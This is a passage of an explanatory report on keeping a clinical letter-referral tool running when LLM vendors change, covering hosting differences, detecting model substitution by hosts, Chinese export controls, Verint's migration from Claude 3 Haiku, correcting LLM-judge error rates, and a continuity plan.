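A hospital that can't run a large open-weight model can pay another company to host it. If that host closes or raises its price, the hospital can often find another. In late 2025, 23 of 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3.1 on AI Ping, a Chinese platform that compares AI services and routes requests to them. But the hospital has to send its letters to the host, which also controls the settings.

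Li and colleagues, who work for the company behind AI Ping, found that hosts of the same model differed in speed, in the longest text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Some return the wrong status code or an empty error message, so a referral tool that uses that code to decide when to pass a letter to a person could miss the failure.

Choosing the host for each request cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%, compared with using the developers' own services. The company has an interest in these results, and the study did not establish that the answers were equally good. It advises customers who need a strict output format to exclude any host that can't provide it, however cheap or fast.

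*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looked at 37 hosted versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Ten used weights compressed to about 4 bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. Hosts may also penalize a model for reusing tokens, and the team had earlier found such a penalty on a model developer's own service. In the referral tool, this could make the model less likely to repeat a diagnosis in the summary after listing it in the diagnoses field.

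A host might also use a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives two possible motives, which are saving money and moving requests away from a busy model. *API-TAIL* describes a test for this:

1. The tester sends 200 different prompts to the service and saves the replies.
2. The tester runs the genuine weights and calculates how surprising each reply is for that model. A token's surprisal, s, is the negative logarithm of its probability. H is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and σ² is its variance. The score for the whole reply is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².
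3. A program finds the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings, which shift all the replies together.
4. The program counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than the host's settings could plausibly explain, another model probably wrote some of them.

When a substitute model answered one request in ten, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap in 13 of the 16 tested combinations of substitute model and request settings. For each of 26 services that had not swapped models, it wrongly reported a swap at most 6.9% of the time. It performed worst when the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, running on its developer's platform with ordinary settings. The method never detected this swap at one request in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time at one in four.

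An audit costs less than 16 cents in service charges, but it requires the genuine weights and a computer that can run them, so customers of proprietary models can't use it.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that even when a host is honest, ordinary operations can mean that a service no longer matches the configuration someone evaluated. It also cites earlier work that found software tests unreliable at detecting subtle substitutions. A clinic therefore still has to rerun its own letters through the model, wherever it is hosted.

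### Chinese developers and export controls

The three best open-weight models in LIFT-Bench, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, all come from Chinese companies. A hospital that relies on future releases from these companies depends partly on Chinese policy, just as a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic depends partly on American policy.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

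The strictest part of China's draft export controls would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key infrastructure (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). Some transfers have needed advance registration since the day of the announcement (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

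The draft therefore doesn't threaten a model that a hospital has already downloaded, but it could delay or prevent the release of a successor. A hospital that uses a hosted Chinese model should save its own copy of the weights, even if it can't run them itself, so that another host could run the model. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are American alternatives.

### What a second vendor adds

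Many developers use a routing layer, which forwards a tool's request to one of several models and converts the request's technical format if necessary. After a switch, the new model still receives a prompt written for the old one, which may be why most projects in Kim's study that already had such a layer migrated late.

A reserve model therefore needs its own tested prompt, which the clinic has to keep up to date. If the clinic adds a sixth field to the referral record in March and revises only the main prompt, the reserve model will still return five fields when the clinic turns it on in September.

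With that work done, a second vendor can greatly reduce downtime. Suppose each service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down for only about 13 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours). But failures aren't independent if both models run on the same cloud or both vendors are subject to the same government order. The reserve should therefore run on a different host, and a small open-weight model on the hospital's own server would be the most independent choice.

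Automatic switching could move patients into a slower queue during a ten-minute fault that nobody notices, if the reserve model marks fewer letters urgent than the main model. The tool should store the model's name with every record and alert staff whenever it switches.

### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a model migration in unusual detail in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. Their company, Verint, sells software that answers questions for call-centre staff, using only the documents it receives. The software handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. The model has to return XML, with a flag for questions it can't answer.

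1. Verint's internal vetting removed many candidates because of bias, privacy, licensing, cost or a lack of hosting in the right regions. Eleven models remained.
2. The team then removed models that couldn't reliably produce the XML. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, failed. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of correct output to its prompt soon fixed it.
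3. The team counted how often each remaining model declined to answer and estimated how often it was correct, compared with Claude 3 Haiku.
4. Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B left the list because they weren't clearly better than the old model. This was stricter than the team's written rule, which required a measurable decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too slow.
5. A style check looked for phrases such as "according to". On the company's own questions, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the share of answers with style faults from 2.1% to 7.5%, so the team left it off.
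6. From the five finalists, the team chose on price, hosting regions and the ability to process files.

The table shows the finalists and their gains over Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, on the company's own questions and on HotpotQA, a public test. The regions are four places outside the United States where Verint needed a model.

| Model | Gain, own questions | Gain, HotpotQA | Regions covered | Price |
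|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 | 8.2 | 1 | High |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.8 | 6.4 | 4 | Low |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 | 5.6 | 1 | Middle |
| Nova Pro | 5.6 | 6.8 | 2 | High |
| Nova 2 Lite | 4.9 | 4.8 | 1 | Middle |

Verint chose the open-weight Qwen3-32B as its main replacement because it was cheap and could run everywhere, including on Verint's own servers. It chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. Claude 4.5 Haiku was more accurate but cost more and covered only one of the four regions. Verint ended up with two models from different developers, but they do different jobs, so neither is a full backup for the other.

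The team revised the old prompt for Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's prompt optimiser and with a program called MIPROv2, but no version was clearly better than the original on both tests. Amazon's version lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about three points. A reserve model may therefore need only small prompt changes, such as adding examples like those that fixed Qwen3-32B's XML, but the team learned this only by testing.

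The result may not carry over fully to a clinic. The tests were only in English, and Claude 3 Haiku was an old, small model that many newer ones could beat. Replacing one of the best models of 2026 without losing accuracy would be harder.

### Correcting an imperfect metric

Verint used an LLM judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, to mark answers as correct or incorrect. To learn how often the judge was wrong, three people graded a sample of the answers. On Verint's own questions, the judge passed 37 of the 40 answers that the graders considered correct and 5 of the 14 that they considered wrong.

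With such a small sample, the judge's true error rates are uncertain. Casey and colleagues describe each rate with a beta distribution, a curve that shows which values are plausible given the counts. They start by treating all values as equally likely, which in effect adds one to each count:

true positive rate = (37 + 1) / (40 + 2) ≈ 0.905

false positive rate = (5 + 1) / (14 + 2) = 0.375

The first rate plausibly lies between 0.82 and 0.97, and the second between 0.19 and 0.58. Bayes' theorem then turns each verdict into a probability that the answer is really correct:

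if the judge passes it: 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) ≈ 0.71

if the judge fails it: 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.625) ≈ 0.13

The judge passed 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers, so the corrected estimate is 0.819 × 0.71 + 0.181 × 0.13, or roughly 60%. A program repeats this calculation many times with different plausible error rates and records the difference between Qwen3-32B and Claude 3 Haiku each time. The middle 90% of these differences is the confidence interval, which ran from 4.2 to 16.2 points in Qwen3-32B's favor.

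The 60% is probably too low. The formula assumes that, before the verdict, each answer is as likely to be wrong as right, but people had accepted about three-quarters of the sample. Another standard correction avoids this assumption:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

It gives (81.9 − 37.5) / (90.5 − 37.5), or about 84%. Both corrections rank the models the same way, so they would support the same choice, but a clinic that needs an absolute rate should use the second.

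The second formula also works for rare faults. The judge in the earlier example, which was right 95% of the time, flagged invented diagnoses in 6.8% of outputs when the true rate was 2%. The formula gives the true rate: (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 2%.

Both methods assume the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. A Claude judge might, for instance, grade Claude's answers more leniently. Casey and colleagues consider this unlikely in their case because the judge had the source documents and a reference answer. A clinic can check for this bias by having people grade some outputs from each candidate model.

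### Catching a change in use

The simplest protection is a regression test. The clinic keeps a fixed set of letters with agreed outputs and runs them through the model every day or week, after any notice from the vendor, and whenever the model name in a reply changes. Since the letters stay the same, a change in the results must come from the model, the software around it or randomness. Running the test several times at the start shows how much randomness to expect.

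A fixed set can reveal a problem much faster than weekly totals. In the earlier example, a new version missed a quarter of the urgent letters, and the problem took about four weeks to show up in the totals. Suppose the set contains 20 urgent letters that the old version always labelled correctly. The new version would get at least one wrong in 99.7% of runs (1 − 0.75^20), so the clinic would probably know on the first day. If the new version missed only 5% of urgent letters, a single run would reveal the problem 64% of the time.

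When the clinic knows about a change in advance, it can also run both models in parallel. Each new letter goes to both models, but staff see only the old model's record. Over four weeks, a clinic with 200 letters a week would collect 800 pairs of records. If the models disagreed about urgency on 5% of them, a clinician would have to read 40 letters to see which was right. This tests the new model on current letters, but is possible only while the old model is still available. With 60 days' notice, the clinic would have to start within the first few weeks to finish in time.

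*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel* (Harada, 2026) borrows an idea from medical laboratories, which check their machines by regularly testing samples with known values. In each of 190 trials, ChatGPT 5.4 had to imagine two things as solid objects and choose the harder one. Some were materials, from marshmallow to steel, and others were ideas that come up in sensitive conversations, such as death, justice and kindness.

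A statistical model turned the choices into a scale on which marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100. Death scored 87 and kindness 14. ChatGPT made the same choice in all 64 repeated pairs. A local model did so in 58 of 64 and rated polycarbonate harder than steel, which would prompt a review before anyone used it with patients.

The idea is to rerun the panel after each update and investigate any large shift. Harada did not test this across an actual update and presents the study only as a feasibility test. Nobody knows whether a model that starts to rate death as softer also gives patients worse advice. For the referral tool, letters with an obvious answer, such as one about a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the body, would make better control samples.

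Hospitals with several tools can combine their warnings. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tools by a shared ability, such as summarising. Suppose three summarising tools each normally get two reports of missing information a month, and in May each gets five. A single tool would get five or more reports by chance in about 5% of months. The three tools together would be expected to get six, and would get 15 or more by chance in only about 0.1% of months. Kellogg and colleagues describe a similar case, where the shared cause is that the model omits information when the input is too long.

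One proposal is for LLM judges to screen outputs often and for people to review the flagged ones. High-risk tools would probably still need their own checks. The proposal is sensible but untested, and a clinic with a single tool can't combine results unless it shares them with other hospitals.

Someone also has to act on a warning. Lawday, a quality leader quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, says that most organisations may have no defined owner for monitoring AI, although they have one for medications and equipment, and recommends appointing one.

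### A minimum continuity plan for the referral tool

The plan below is for the clinic with 200 letters a week. Before the tool goes live, the clinic should have:

- a record of the exact model version, its host and its earliest retirement date, with a reminder six months before that date
- copies of the prompt, schema, test letters and reference outputs outside the vendor's service
- 20 or more control letters that run every morning, before any patient's letter
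- a named person, and a deputy, who receive the vendor's notices and can switch the tool off
- a written rule for when to switch it off, such as one missed emergency or two changed urgency labels among the control letters
- a log of which model version processed each letter

| Event | What the tool does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| One letter fails its checks | Retries once or twice, then sends the letter to a person | Read the letter the same day |
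| The service stops | Holds new letters and alerts the owner | Start reading by hand after two working hours |
| Control letters fail, or the model's name changes | Stops before processing any patients' letters | Read by hand while the owner investigates |
| The vendor announces a retirement | Continues | Choose and test a replacement, then run both models in parallel |

This clinic can do without a reserve model. Without the tool, its staff would have an extra 2 hours 40 minutes of work each working day, and the clinic has to decide in advance who will do it. The regional service receives 2,000 letters a day. At five minutes a letter, reading them would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff, so the service needs a tested reserve model on a different host.

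To run without a model, the clinic needs a shared inbox, a one-page form with the tool's five fields, and a list of the criteria for each urgency level. One person first skims every new letter for emergencies, which may take half a minute each. Staff then read the letters GPs have marked urgent, followed by the rest in order of arrival. A search for words such as "stroke" or "cancer" can move a letter up the queue, but no letter should become "routine" because the search found nothing.

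Staff should practise this for half a day each month. Kellogg and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for important tasks, because a hospital can't easily switch off a model if its staff have lost the skill it replaced.

The control letters must pass again before the tool restarts. If the new version processed letters before anyone noticed the change, the owner uses the log to find them all, and a clinician rereads them, starting with those marked "routine".
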